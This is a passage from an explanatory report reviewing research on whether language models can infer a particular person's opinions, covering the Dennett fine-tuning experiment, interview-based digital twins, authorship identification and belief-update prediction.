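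The model matched the person's choice 31% of the time. Wigbels and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected by chance and conclude that the histories carry a detectable signal. But chance is a weak baseline here, because the participants answered 64% of the questions correctly. Always choosing the correct option, without using the histories, would have matched them about twice as often as the model did. The model also did badly at predicting which questions a person would get wrong. It was right 54% of the time, against 64% for assuming that everybody always answers correctly. One explanation that Wigbels and colleagues offer is that a search history records what people looked up, so it doesn't show the gaps in their knowledge.

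The closest test for opinions uses data from Debate.org, a website where users voted on the motions of other people's debates. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) turned each vote by 5,775 users into a statement of the form "I agree with the following: euthanasia should be legal". They gave a model the earliest 80% of each user's votes and asked it to predict the rest. To prevent copying, they removed any earlier vote worded very similarly to a test item.

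They scored the predictions by macro F1, which averages performance on "agree" and "disagree" so that a model can't do well by always choosing the commoner answer. Guessing scores about 50. Averaged over nine models, the results were:

- 50.5 with no information about the user
- 56.0 with the user's demographic profile
- 56.5 with the user's earlier votes
- 57.8 with both

Earlier opinions therefore added very little to the profile. But the profile was unusually informative because it could include the user's own description of their politics and religion, and a label such as "libertarian" or "agnostic" already tells us some of a person's opinions. This probably explains part of the pattern across topics. On religion, the profile alone scored 63.1 and the earlier votes scored 62.3. On sport, where no such label helps, the votes scored higher than the profile, at 52.3 to 48.4.

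The best of the nine models reached 63.5 with both kinds of information, but all nine were small, so a current frontier model might do considerably better. A vote also contains much less information than a column, because it records which side somebody took but not why, and the columnist's reason was what would decide the boiler question. To find out what a model can do with reasons, researchers need someone who has written many of them down.

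### The Dennett experiment

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who died in 2024, spent half a century writing about consciousness, free will and what it is to have a belief. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned a model on his work with his permission. The first author is Eric Schwitzgebel, whose dispositional account of belief came up earlier. They used the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model before ChatGPT. That model is now outdated, but the experiment's design still shows what a model built this way can and can't demonstrate.

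Dennett supplied his philosophical writings in digital form. The researchers removed headers, footnotes and scanning errors from 15 books and 269 articles and cut the text into 1,828 segments, 254 of them from published interviews. The segments totaled about three million tokens. The researchers trained the model in four passes through the whole set.

The researchers then wrote ten questions on subjects such as God, the self and animal suffering, and Dennett answered each in writing, in 40 to 122 words. They put the same questions to the model in a prompt that labelled each question as an interviewer's and ended with Dennett's name, so that the model would write his reply. They kept four of the model's answers to each question. They rejected answers that were much shorter than Dennett's, one that described his view in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they never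 chose between answers on quality. They also cut the answers to a similar length and made the punctuation uniform.

The participants saw Dennett's answer alongside four from the model and had to pick it out, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers recruited 25 experts on Dennett, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of his work, and predicted that they would be right at least 80% of the time. They were right 51% of the time. If an expert either recognises the real answer or guesses blindly, that means recognising it in about 39% of cases. The 302 readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog did nearly as well, at 48%. Another 98 people, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, had to pick the answer of "the actual human philosopher" and were right 24% of the time, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

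The model hadn't simply copied its training texts. The researchers searched its 40 answers for strings of six or more words that also appeared in those texts and found 21, mostly book titles and stock phrases of academic philosophy. Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, adds that an early version of GPTZero, a program for detecting AI text, judged all 40 answers to be human-written.

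The experts did best on two questions about other philosophers, David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, where 80% and 76% of them picked the real answer. Some participants later explained that they could tell because Dennett had called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used their surnames.

The experts did worst on the question of whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they aren't autonomous agents and can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only 5 of the 25 experts picked his answer. Eleven picked an answer from the model that said some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, and cited the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT. Eight picked an answer that treated the inner representations of chess computers as a kind of fiction.

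The experts had good reason for their choice, because Dennett's early work on belief can suggest that we should attribute beliefs to machines quite freely, and his new answer seemed to conflict with that. He later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he did think that chess computers are very limited agents whose moves we can predict by attributing beliefs to them.

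The experts rated every answer from 1, "not at all like what Dennett might say", to 5, "exactly like". Two other answers from the model averaged only 1.2. One described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". The other stated that chimpanzees are very unlikely to suffer and compared treating animals humanely to treating a stone humanely. Participants who didn't know Dennett's work gave the answer about consciousness an average of 3.59 for resemblance to a real philosopher, compared with 3.11 for Dennett's own answers.

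### Why passing as someone is a weak test of agreeing with them

The experiment measured whether people could tell the answers apart, which the researchers offered as an indirect measure of the quality of the model's prose. For several reasons, the results may not show whether the model shared Dennett's opinions.

A model's answer can pass as Dennett's even when it contradicts his view. When judging the answers about robots, the experts compared each one with their own idea of Dennett, formed from the same books used to build the model. Where his view differed from the books, an answer that followed the books seemed more authentic than one that gave his actual view. A high score on this kind of test may therefore show that the model and the judges have made the same mistake.

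Vague answers also do well. On free will, 11 experts chose an answer from the model that called the question huge and complex and pointed out that there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism, as Dennett did, often open this way, but the answer reaches no conclusion. In his own reply, which eight experts chose, Dennett said plainly that we have free will. A columnist's imitator could likewise succeed by writing that boiler bans raise difficult questions about freedom and the climate.

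Participants could also reject an answer from the model that agreed with Dennett completely. If the model had given Dennett's exact assessment of Chalmers but called him "Chalmers", a participant who noticed "Dave" in another answer would still have rejected it. And because participants had to choose one answer out of five, choosing one of the model's answers counted as an error even if it shared Dennett's view.

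The ratings come closer to a test of opinion. The experts rated Dennett's answers clearly higher, at an average of 3.73 against 2.34 for the model's, but they were still rating resemblance. A direct test would be to ask the author whether each answer is right, as some later projects have done with the people they modelled. The author should probably also be able to add a sentence, because the answer Dennett wrote to the robot question at the time left out something he thought important.

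### Style and content

Since 2023, researchers have learned more about how models imitate style and how easily a shared topic can be mistaken for it. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could imitate 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, blogs and forum posts. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and had to write that text in the same style. A program trained on the writers' real work then listed the five people most likely to have written the model's version.

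For the news articles, the right journalist was among the five about 87% to 93% of the time, out of 50 candidates. This is weak evidence of good imitation, because the figure was still 84% to 88% when the models received the summary but no samples of the author's writing. Journalists cover distinct subjects, so the attribution program could find the right one from the subject alone. On blogs, with 100 candidates, samples raised the figure from 16% to 20% up to 38% to 44%, but the models still failed more often than not. Supplying ten samples instead of two made little difference.

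Davoudi and colleagues found the same confusion when they reversed the task. They gave GPT-4 twenty tweets by one user and asked it which tweets in another set the same user had written. When the other tweets in the set were random, its F1 score was 93 to 95 out of 100. When they were about similar topics, the score fell to between 76 and 83.

Desai and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of topic using 34 new research papers. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. In 12% of cases, one of the two was an author of the paper. This rose to 53% when the model saw the title and abstract, and to 76% when it saw the full text and was asked directly who wrote it. The full text contains more of the author's ideas as well as more of their style, so the increase can't be credited to style alone. Paraphrasing gives a cleaner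 comparison because it removes much of the style and keeps the content. When another model reworded a set of private peer reviews to disguise their authors, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. Much of the accuracy therefore depended on style, but content was enough to identify some reviewers.

Only one of these studies asked the people being modeled to judge the results. Davoudi and colleagues recruited 19 Twitter users and had four models write tweets for each, based on the user's biography, follower counts and 50 of their tweets. Each participant rated 20 of the generated tweets, five from each model, on a scale from "definitely not me" to "definitely me". As a check, the researchers mixed in two of the participant's real tweets, and they excluded seven people who did not rate their own tweets as at least "probably me". The remaining 12 rated between 39 and 44 of each model's 60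 tweets as "probably me" or "definitely me", or 70% overall.

The sample is tiny, and more than a third of the people who took part were excluded because they didn't recognise their own writing, which shows how unreliable this sort of judgement is. A bigger problem is that Davoudi and colleagues asked how likely the participant would be to write each tweet, which doesn't measure whether they agree with it. Someone might say yes to a tweet complaining about a late train, but that wouldn't show that the model had inferred any of their opinions. They might also say no to a tweet they fully agree with because they'd never post it publicly. The models' rankings suggest this difference only weakly, since the gaps were five tweets in 60. DeepSeek's tweets were closest in meaning to the users' real ones but got the fewest positive ratings, while Llama's reused more of the users' own wording and tied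 for first place with Gemini's.

A useful test of a model of someone's beliefs would hold the style constant and vary the opinion, which none of these studies did. For example, the columnist could read two paragraphs in a close imitation of their style, one for the boiler ban and one against it, and say which matches their view.

### What limits the source

Some of the difficulty lies in the writing itself, and a better model wouldn't remove it. The most basic limit is that people choose their topics and their readers. The evidence for this is mainly reasoning, since none of these experiments compared what people wrote for one audience with what they wrote for another or kept to themselves. The search histories offer the nearest evidence on topics. They covered things that people often look up, such as Germany's highest mountain and a common type of company, much better than school subjects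 such as cell division, which people may know well. Similarly, the columnist's silence about boilers could mean that they have no view, that the editor wanted something else, or that many readers had just bought one. "Dave" and "Jerry" may be a small example of the effect of audience, if Dennett used surnames in print and first names when he answered colleagues.

A model can also mix a writer's old views with newer ones. Asked about free will in a 2022 experiment, the Dennett model once replied that his book *Freedom Evolves*, published in 2003, would appear the following year. The researchers had trained the model on undated segments of his writing, so it could answer as the Dennett of any decade. An abandoned opinion given in the same confident voice is harder to spot than a wrong date. The robot answer may be an example, although Dennett's later comment suggests that his view had changed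 less than the experts thought. Dating each document in the prompt would help a model favor recent statements, but it wouldn't help with views the writer gave up without saying so in print.

There is better evidence that genre matters, though it concerns traits and style rather than beliefs. In *Language Models Model Us*, GPT-3.5 identified an author's gender 90% of the time from dating profiles and 80% of the time from student essays on set topics. The researchers think the type of writing may explain the whole drop, because a dating profile is partly about its author. Wang and colleagues found that imitation worked much better in news and email than in blogs, but they always tested it within a single genre because they lacked collections in which the same person writes in several. None of these studies tested whether opinions learned from someone's academic papers match those in that person's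 emails. The same columnist could seem certain in an op-ed, which usually needs a firm conclusion, and undecided in a research paper, which needs qualifications.

AI tools now write some of the text that appears under a person's name. Desai and colleagues ran 1,559 recent public peer reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector, which flagged 770 of them as AI-generated. The models named the human author of only 1% to 4% of the flagged reviews, while Opus 5.5 named the author of 28% of the others. So AI drafting removes most of the cues to identity, but this test doesn't show whether it also distorts the opinions. Someone can dictate a firm view and let a model polish the sentences. In a sample of such documents, Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time. The harder case is a sentence that a model added and the author let through. If the columnist asked for 800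 words on heating and approved a draft with a line in favour of "sensible regulation", a later model would read that line as the columnist's opinion, when it may only be something the columnist didn't mind.

Famous authors raise the opposite problem, because a model has already been trained on their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum name and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then had Opus 5.5 guess the author of each comment. It recognised the intended user in at least one imitation 45% of the time for the 166 accounts that it said it knew and could identify from real comments, and never for the 149 that it neither knew nor could identify. The model was judging its own work, but the contrast shows that a name alone can be enough for a model to reproduce a good deal of how a person writes.

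This complicates the blank run. If researchers remove a well-known columnist's articles from the prompt but leave the name, the model may still draw on articles from its training data. They would need a run without the name as well, and good results for famous people would be weak evidence that the method works for a private person with forty emails. The Dennett experiment has the same weakness. GPT-3 had trained on books, Wikipedia and a large part of the web before it was fine-tuned on the 1,828 segments, and the experts compared Dennett only with the fine-tuned version, so their scores can't show how much of the resemblance came from fine-tuning and how much GPT-3 already had.

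## Self-descriptions, interviews and questionnaires compared

To compare what different sources reveal about a person, researchers need to give one model several kinds of material about the same people and ask it the same questions. Park and colleagues did this with 1,052 US adults, who each wrote a paragraph about themselves, gave a two-hour interview and filled in long questionnaires. The participants produced all of this at the researchers' request, so the study compares ways of eliciting information and doesn't test writing they had already produced. But it measures how much each kind of material adds for private individuals, which the Dennett experiment couldn't do.

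The team first published results in 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 2026 version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its figures replace the earlier ones.

### How the study worked

A survey firm recruited the participants, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant first talked to the AI interviewer. The researchers took its script from the American Voices Project, an existing programme of long interviews with Americans, so that they couldn't tailor the questions to their own tests. The interviewer first asks for the person's life story, then about family, neighbourhood, work, politics, policing, race, health, religion and money.

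The script had 99 questions, each with a time limit. After every answer, a language model decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on. It might ask someone who mentioned loving nature as a child in New Hampshire whether they remembered any particular trails, but it went to the next question when someone gave their profession as "dentist". On average, the interviewer asked 82 follow-ups and the participant spoke about 6,500 words.

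Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also completed a 44-item personality inventory, played five games for real money and took part in five short experiments. At the end they wrote the paragraph, describing themselves as they might to a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys, games and experiments, which let the researchers measure retest agreement.

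For each participant, the researchers put one of five kinds of material in the model's prompt:

- five demographic facts (ideology, party, race, gender and age)
- the self-written paragraph
- the person's questionnaire answers
- the interview transcript
- the transcript and the questionnaire answers together

The researchers removed only the questionnaire answers to the questions they were then asking the model, so the model could still see the person's answers to some closely related questions. For example, when it predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, it could see that person's view of sex between young teenagers.

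The interview overlapped less with the test questions, since the researchers had dropped the 27 GSS questions that nearly repeated something in the script. Most of these concerned facts such as education, marriage and parents' jobs, but others covered party and religion. Astrological sign was also dropped, because the interviewer had asked for a date of birth. Keeping the 27 questions would have raised the interview's score from 69.4% on 150 questions to 72.4% on 177.

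### Accuracy on the survey questions

| What the prediction used | Correct answers | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the distance from modal baseline to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Questionnaire | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
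| Interview and questionnaire | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Both, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are calculated for this report from the published averages. Park and colleagues report a version of the ratio, averaged person by person, but not the share of the distance. The ratio overstates what the interview adds here too, because the interview scores 87% (69.4 divided by 79.5) but the modal baseline already scores 75%. Measured from that baseline, the interview covers half the distance to retest agreement, and the interview and questionnaire together cover two thirds.

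The modal baseline has an unfair advantage, because it uses other participants' answers to the question being predicted, which the prompted model doesn't have. When the researchers instead used the most common answers from the public 2022 GSS, they matched 56.3% of their participants' answers on the 132 questions the surveys shared. Against that baseline, all the models look slightly better.

The self-written paragraph added almost nothing. In one example of fewer than 100 words, a 20-year-old New Yorker mentions family, friends, travel and a love of the outdoors, but not politics. The demographic facts include ideology and party, which may be why they did slightly better. Participants also wrote their paragraphs after a long interview, surveys and games, so they may not have put much effort into the writing. The result shows that a short, general self-description is a poor source, but it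 is weak evidence about how useful forty columns would be.

The interview and the questionnaire tied overall, but each did better on different subjects. The interview led on background, work, religion, class and well-being, and the questionnaire led on the sections about attitudes. Using both improved accuracy in every section, by one to six points. The researchers also scored the same predictions against the answers people gave two weeks later. The questionnaire's accuracy fell by 1.6 points and the interview's by 0.9, which left the interview slightly ahead. A questionnaire may partly capture how a person happened to answer that day.

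The 75.2% came from Qwen3.5-27B, a model with publicly available weights, after it was fine-tuned on other participants. Before fine-tuning, it scored 69.0% with the interview and questionnaire. When the researchers trained it with only demographic facts about each person, it scored 62.2%, so the training helped mainly when the model also had detailed material to interpret. Decision trees, a standard statistical method that doesn't use a language model, scored 72.6% with questionnaire answers and demographics. They also had to learn from hundreds of other people's answers to each target question. Training either system this way to predict the columnist's view of the boiler ban would require many other people's answers to the same question.

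The trees were of little use with the interviews. The researchers converted each transcript into a list of numbers for the trees, which were then 61.6% accurate, about the same as with five demographic facts. Opus 5.5, which could read the transcripts, was almost eight percentage points more accurate.

The choice of model didn't change the comparison much. Opus 5.5 scored about four points higher than GPT-4o with every kind of material, but the interview's lead over demographics was similar, at 9.0 points with Opus 5.5 and 9.4 with GPT-4o. Extra reasoning made no measurable difference in a check on 64 participants, which suggests that the material limited accuracy more than the model's reasoning did.

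### The person or the type

To see how closely the twins reflected particular people, Park and colleagues compared the answers of 200 twins with those of a generic model that had no information about the person. Twins built from demographics matched the generic model's answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. Twins built from the interview and questionnaire matched the generic model's answers 64% of the time and the real person's answers 73% of the time.

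The twins were also compared with a demographic stereotype, meaning the answers the model gave from a few demographic facts. Twins built from the self-written paragraph agreed with the stereotype 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person they represented. Twins built from both rich sources agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the stereotype.

Even these twins' opinions followed ideology too closely. The average correlation between a political or social attitude and the person's ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among twins built from demographics, and 0.38 among twins built from the richer material. A twin of the columnist would therefore tend to express the views that usually go with supporting a carbon tax, and miss some of the columnist's unusual views.

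The twins' answers were also too consistent. In a second run, the twins with both sources repeated 95% of their GSS answers, while the same participants repeated 80% of theirs after two weeks. A twin like this may give a person's most likely answer, but it doesn't reproduce the range of answers the person might give, which was Brunet's aim.

### Personality and economic games

The personality inventory measures the Big Five traits. For each person, the researchers correlated the twin's five trait scores with the person's own. The average correlation was 0.73 with demographics, 0.75 with the paragraph, 0.82 with the questionnaire, 0.83 with the interview, and 0.86 with the questionnaire and interview together. The retest correlation was 0.95. In the questionnaire condition, the researchers hid every item about the trait they were predicting.

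These correlations look high partly because most people have similar profiles. The twins built from demographics predicted people's trait scores with an average error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the sample's average profile. With both rich sources, the error fell to 0.47, compared with 0.30 when people were retested. The correlation across people, a harder test, averaged 0.56 for the interview, compared with 0.86 on retest.

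Richer material didn't improve predictions of people's choices in the games. In one game, a player decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger. In another, four players each decided how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics or the paragraph, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with the questionnaire, alone or combined with the interview. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

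The transcripts contained very little about how people would play. Opus 5.5 searched 200 of them for evidence and found no explicit answers, and grounds for an inference in only 5.5% of cases. The twins also overestimated how often people would choose what earned them the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews bring out the values people express but may not show how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If so, the games support Schwitzgebel's warning that a model can learn what someone says and still miss part of what they believe. But the games test this only narrowly, because sharing $5 with a stranger depends on much besides belief.

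### Why the interviews helped

When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, Opus 5.5's accuracy on the GSS fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 1,300 or so of the participant's words kept about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over the modal baseline. Because the cuts were random, those words still covered many parts of the person's life and opinions. The first 24 minutes of an interview, which are mostly about childhood and family, might give much lower accuracy.

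The speakers' wording mattered little. The researchers had a model turn each transcript into bullet points that kept the content and dropped the person's way of talking, and accuracy was still 68.7%. Wording mattered much more when Desai and colleagues asked models to identify who wrote peer reviews. Style helps a model work out who someone is, but it adds little when the model already has the content of their views.

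Condensing has had mixed results elsewhere. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that raw survey answers gave more accurate twins than a written summary did in all three models they tried. The difference ranged from 0.3 points to almost ten, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. But the summaries were about as good for ranking people on each question, so they seem to have preserved most of what distinguishes one person from another. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) tested a three-part profile of a person's background, way of making decisions, and preferences. The profile was modestly more accurate than the full survey answers when the model could also draw inferences while writing it.

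To find out where the interview's correct answers came from, Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and look for the answer to each of the 150 questions. The transcripts stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. One participant mentioned being on disability benefits for about 17 years, which practically settles whether they have a supervisor at work. Another distrusted banks and preferred credit unions, which answers a question about confidence in banks. Some inferences were looser, such as predicting a view on the death penalty from the remark "I am very liberal or progressive".

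The transcripts were much more informative about facts than about opinions. They stated or implied the answer to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but to only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes and 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. They explicitly answered only 2% and 1% of these two kinds of attitude question. Even on questions where the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied an answer, the interview still beat demographics by about five points. The researchers can't fully explain this, but many hints, each too weak to support an inference alone, may add up to a better guess.

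A person's other questionnaire answers stated the answer to just 5.5% of the questions but stated or implied it for 54.8%. This fits the questionnaire's lead on attitudes. Someone's opinion of one kind of government spending is good evidence about their opinion of another, and people can give many such opinions in a few minutes of a questionnaire, while most of a two-hour interview may be about their childhood, health and rent.

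### Public figures and their past interviews

*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,000 famous people, so it could use interviews that already existed. It collected 23,536 public interviews with people in fields such as film, sport, science and business, and split them into about 671,000 questions and answers. A model could use the oldest 80% of each person's interviews and had to answer questions from the newest 20%.

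The main comparison covered 100 people with especially long records. GPT-4.1 answered as each of them with different material in its prompt, and three other models judged the answers. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, except for the multiple-choice questions, which test facts from the later interviews and needed no judge.

| Material in the prompt | Similarity to the real answer (1 to 5) | Answers contradicting known facts | Multiple-choice questions correct |
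|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 2.21 | 19.9% | 85.9% |
| Wikipedia profile | 2.17 | 20.1% | 86.0% |
| 100 past answers to similar questions | 2.61 | 14.9% | 87.7% |
| 1,000 past answers | 2.62 | 12.4% | 89.3% |

Giving GPT-4.1 a Wikipedia profile along with the person's name barely improved its results. The model had probably learned most of the profile's contents in training, and a profile in the third person contains few of the subject's opinions. The multiple-choice scores may have been high because the model remembered these people well or because the wrong options were easy to reject. Every prompt included the person's name, so these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

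Past interviews helped, although the differences were smaller when GPT-4o was the judge than when Claude was. Even the best similarity scores from Claude were below 3, the level that stands for moderate overlap. These scores are hard to interpret because there is no retest figure to compare them with, and an actor might well give two interviewers quite different answers to the same question. The scores are also rough. When the judge put two answers one point apart, human annotators agreed about which was better only 46% of the time, compared with 94% when the gap was three points.

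Relevance mattered more than quantity. With GPT-4o as the judge, ten past answers to similar questions gave a similarity score of 3.46, while 100 random past answers gave 3.38. A builder trying to predict the columnist's view of the boiler ban would probably do better with one column about insulation grants than with a dozen about train fares.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, separately on each person's interviews. Compared with the same model with 100 past answers in its prompt, the fine-tuned versions matched people's personalities more closely and did better on the multiple-choice questions (79.0% against 75.4%), but contradicted known facts more often (in 16.6% of answers against 13.8%). Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model how someone talks but not what they know, though the multiple-choice results make this less clear-cut.

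All of this material and the test questions came from interviews, so the study shows that old interviews help a model predict newer ones. It doesn't compare interviews with these people's writing, though many of them must have published books, articles or posts.

### Reasons as well as answers

The boiler question depends on why the columnist supports the carbon tax, so a model should do better when it is given people's reasons. *PRIMEX* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek, 2025) tested this with 858 US residents. Each answered 30 opinion questions from three Pew Research Center surveys, on medicine and food, economic inequality, and what America will be like in 2050. For nine of the questions, they also explained their answers in writing. One person who favoured animal experiments, for example, wrote that most vaccines and cancer drugs had come from such experiments.

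GPT-4o then predicted the other 21 answers. With only demographic facts, it was right 42.4% of the time. Adding the person's nine answers raised this to 45.2%, and also adding the nine explanations raised it to 48.1%, so the explanations helped about as much as the answers.

But some of that gain didn't depend on the person's real reasons. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o to invent an explanation from a person's demographics and their answer. With these invented explanations in the prompt, accuracy was 46.3%, so made-up reasons produced more than a third of the gain. They may have helped the model by spelling out what a typical person with that opinion thinks. The real explanations raised accuracy by a further 1.8 points, which is a better estimate of what the participants' own reasons contributed.

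In a second test, all the material about a person's opinions came from the survey on medicine and food, and the model had to predict their answers on the other two subjects. Explanations raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the models had difficulty applying reasons from one subject to another. But this prompt contained three explanations instead of nine, which may also have contributed to the smaller gain.

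The most helpful explanations were more than twice as long as the least helpful and more similar to the test questions. A reason for supporting a carbon tax is closely related to a ban on gas boilers, so the boiler question should be one of the easier cases. The same reason would probably reveal much less about the columnist's view of animal testing.

### Length, topic and follow-up questions

These studies don't separate the possible explanations for the interview's success. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interview was dozens of times longer than a typical self-description, covered many more subjects and included follow-up questions, any of which could explain why it did ten points better.

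Kinzinger and Hartmann varied only the amount of material given to twins of 500 members of a German household panel. They started each twin with 38 demographic answers and added up to 728 others in four equal batches. With one of their models, Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.2%, with credit for near misses. The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones, averaged over questions, rose more, from 0.27 to 0.50. Across all the models, most of the improvement came from the second and third batches. Adding questions in random order worked just as well as starting with those on which people differ most, which the researchers had expected to be the most useful. However, a Columbia University team found almost no gain from long questionnaires when it tested twins on a wide range of new experiments.

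The closest test of follow-up questions is in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned homeowners to one of two spoken interviews about replacing windows and doors. In one, 139 people talked to an AI interviewer that could probe their answers, and in the other, 154 people answered fixed questions on the same topics with no follow-ups. People in the first group spoke more, averaging 952 words against 609, and on most topics they covered more of the themes the researchers were looking for.

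A model then predicted how each person would react to advertisements and marketing claims that the interview hadn't mentioned. On people's ratings, again with credit for near misses, the twins from adaptive interviews scored 74.3% and the twins from fixed interviews scored 74.2%. The two kinds of twin were just as close on the ranking of marketing claims, so the extra detail didn't improve the predictions.

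This is only weak evidence against follow-up questions, because neither interview helped much. Twins with demographic facts alone already scored about 73% on the ratings, which left little room for a better interview to raise the score. The full twins also had people's answers to questionnaires about thrift and other consumer traits, so the small gain may not have come from the interviews. The interviewer was also trying to learn how people buy windows, but the twins were tested on predicting how people react to an advertisement. Deng and colleagues found that predictions were more accurate when the reasons people later gave for their reactions had already come up in the interview. Telling the model how the person had reacted to one similar advertisement also improved its predictions of their ratings. An interviewer who knows what the model will have to predict could ask follow-up questions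 about it, but this experiment didn't test that.

No study described so far gives a model both a large written record and an interview from the same people. A brief search found none that matches the two in length and compares them on the same held-out questions, though one may exist. Such a study would show most directly whether a model learns more about the columnist's beliefs from an interview than from more columns.

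Equal length wouldn't be enough to make the comparison fair. Eight columns of 800 words contain about as many words as one of the two-hour interviews, but all eight might be about energy, while the interview also covers the columnist's family, health and religion. The interview would probably do better on a broad survey like the GSS just because it covered more of the subjects, and the columns might do better on twenty questions about energy policy for the same reason. Researchers could separate the effect of the source from that of the subject by adding an interview limited to the topics of the columns. They could also measure the value of follow-up questions by giving half of the writers the same interview without them.

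## Predicting answers in new situations

A model that correctly predicts the columnist's opposition to the boiler ban may still be wrong about their view if the government later offers to pay for every household's heat pump. A columnist who objected to the cost of the ban might then support it, while one who objected to the compulsion probably wouldn't. Predicting a belief update, which is a change in someone's view when a fact or circumstance changes, may therefore require knowing more about the person than predicting their current view. Some researchers have tested predictions in new situations by changing the circumstances, and others by asking people about subjects far from anything in their record.

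### Reactions to changed circumstances

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of prediction on the same people in *HugAgent*. They recruited more than 120 participants online and kept 54 after quality checks. The topics were healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where). In a questionnaire, participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5, then said how certain changes would affect their opinion. A chatbot also interviewed them, asking 8 to 20 questions and choosing follow-ups based on which reasons seemed most important to the person's view.

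This produced 1,742 test items. In 356 of them, the model read some of a person's interview answers and inferred another of their current views, such as whether more reliable technology would make them more or less favourable to cameras. In the other 1,386, it predicted how a person's views would change, such as how they would feel about cameras if the operator kept footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on the ten-point scale, or within one on the five-point scale.

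| | Current views | Belief updates |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Commonest answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o, the person's answers on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o, the person's answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best system tested | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

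The best system for current views gave the model the full interview and then repeated the most relevant answers. For updates, the best was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The top scores closed about 62% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and retest agreement for current views, but only 38% for updates. Several models, including GPT-5-mini, did no better on updates than always guessing the most common answer, although their average error was much smaller. All the models are at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

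The retest figures come from only 13 people, and their confidence intervals run from about 80% to 90%. If the true retest figure for current views is near 80%, the best system was already close to it. The 17-point gap for updates is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when it received the person's answers on a different topic. Those answers were no more useful than demographic facts for predicting current views, and only slightly more useful for predicting updates. For updates, accuracy was just 39.3% with another person's answers on the right topic. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match questions to related remarks rather than work out how the person reasons. They may be right, but the test can't rule out the simpler explanation that someone's opinion of cameras is a poor guide to their opinion of zoning. To separate the two explanations,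 researchers would need to know how well a close friend, or a statistical method trained on many people's answers, could predict answers across topics.

More interview material did little to improve accuracy on updates. As the prompt grew from five answers to the full interview, accuracy on current views rose by about five points from 71.1%, though with wide error margins. Accuracy on updates stayed within one point of 66.2%. For 43% of the combinations of person and topic, the amount of material did not affect accuracy on updates. Removing the few most informative answers reduced accuracy more than replacing later, less informative ones with unrelated text.

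The models also predicted "no change" too often. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's opinion would move only 49% of the time, but when it detected a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. A model with this bias could correctly infer that free heat pumps weaken the case against a boiler ban and still fail to predict that the columnist would change sides.

These updates may not accurately measure how participants' views would shift, because participants were predicting their own reactions to an imagined change. Someone who says a two-day limit on footage would persuade them to support cameras might feel differently when one is installed outside their house.

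### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Columbia University, moved much further from the original material in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions in four sessions that took about two and a half hours in total. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, and others measured reasoning ability, attitudes to risk and money, and willingness to buy particular products.

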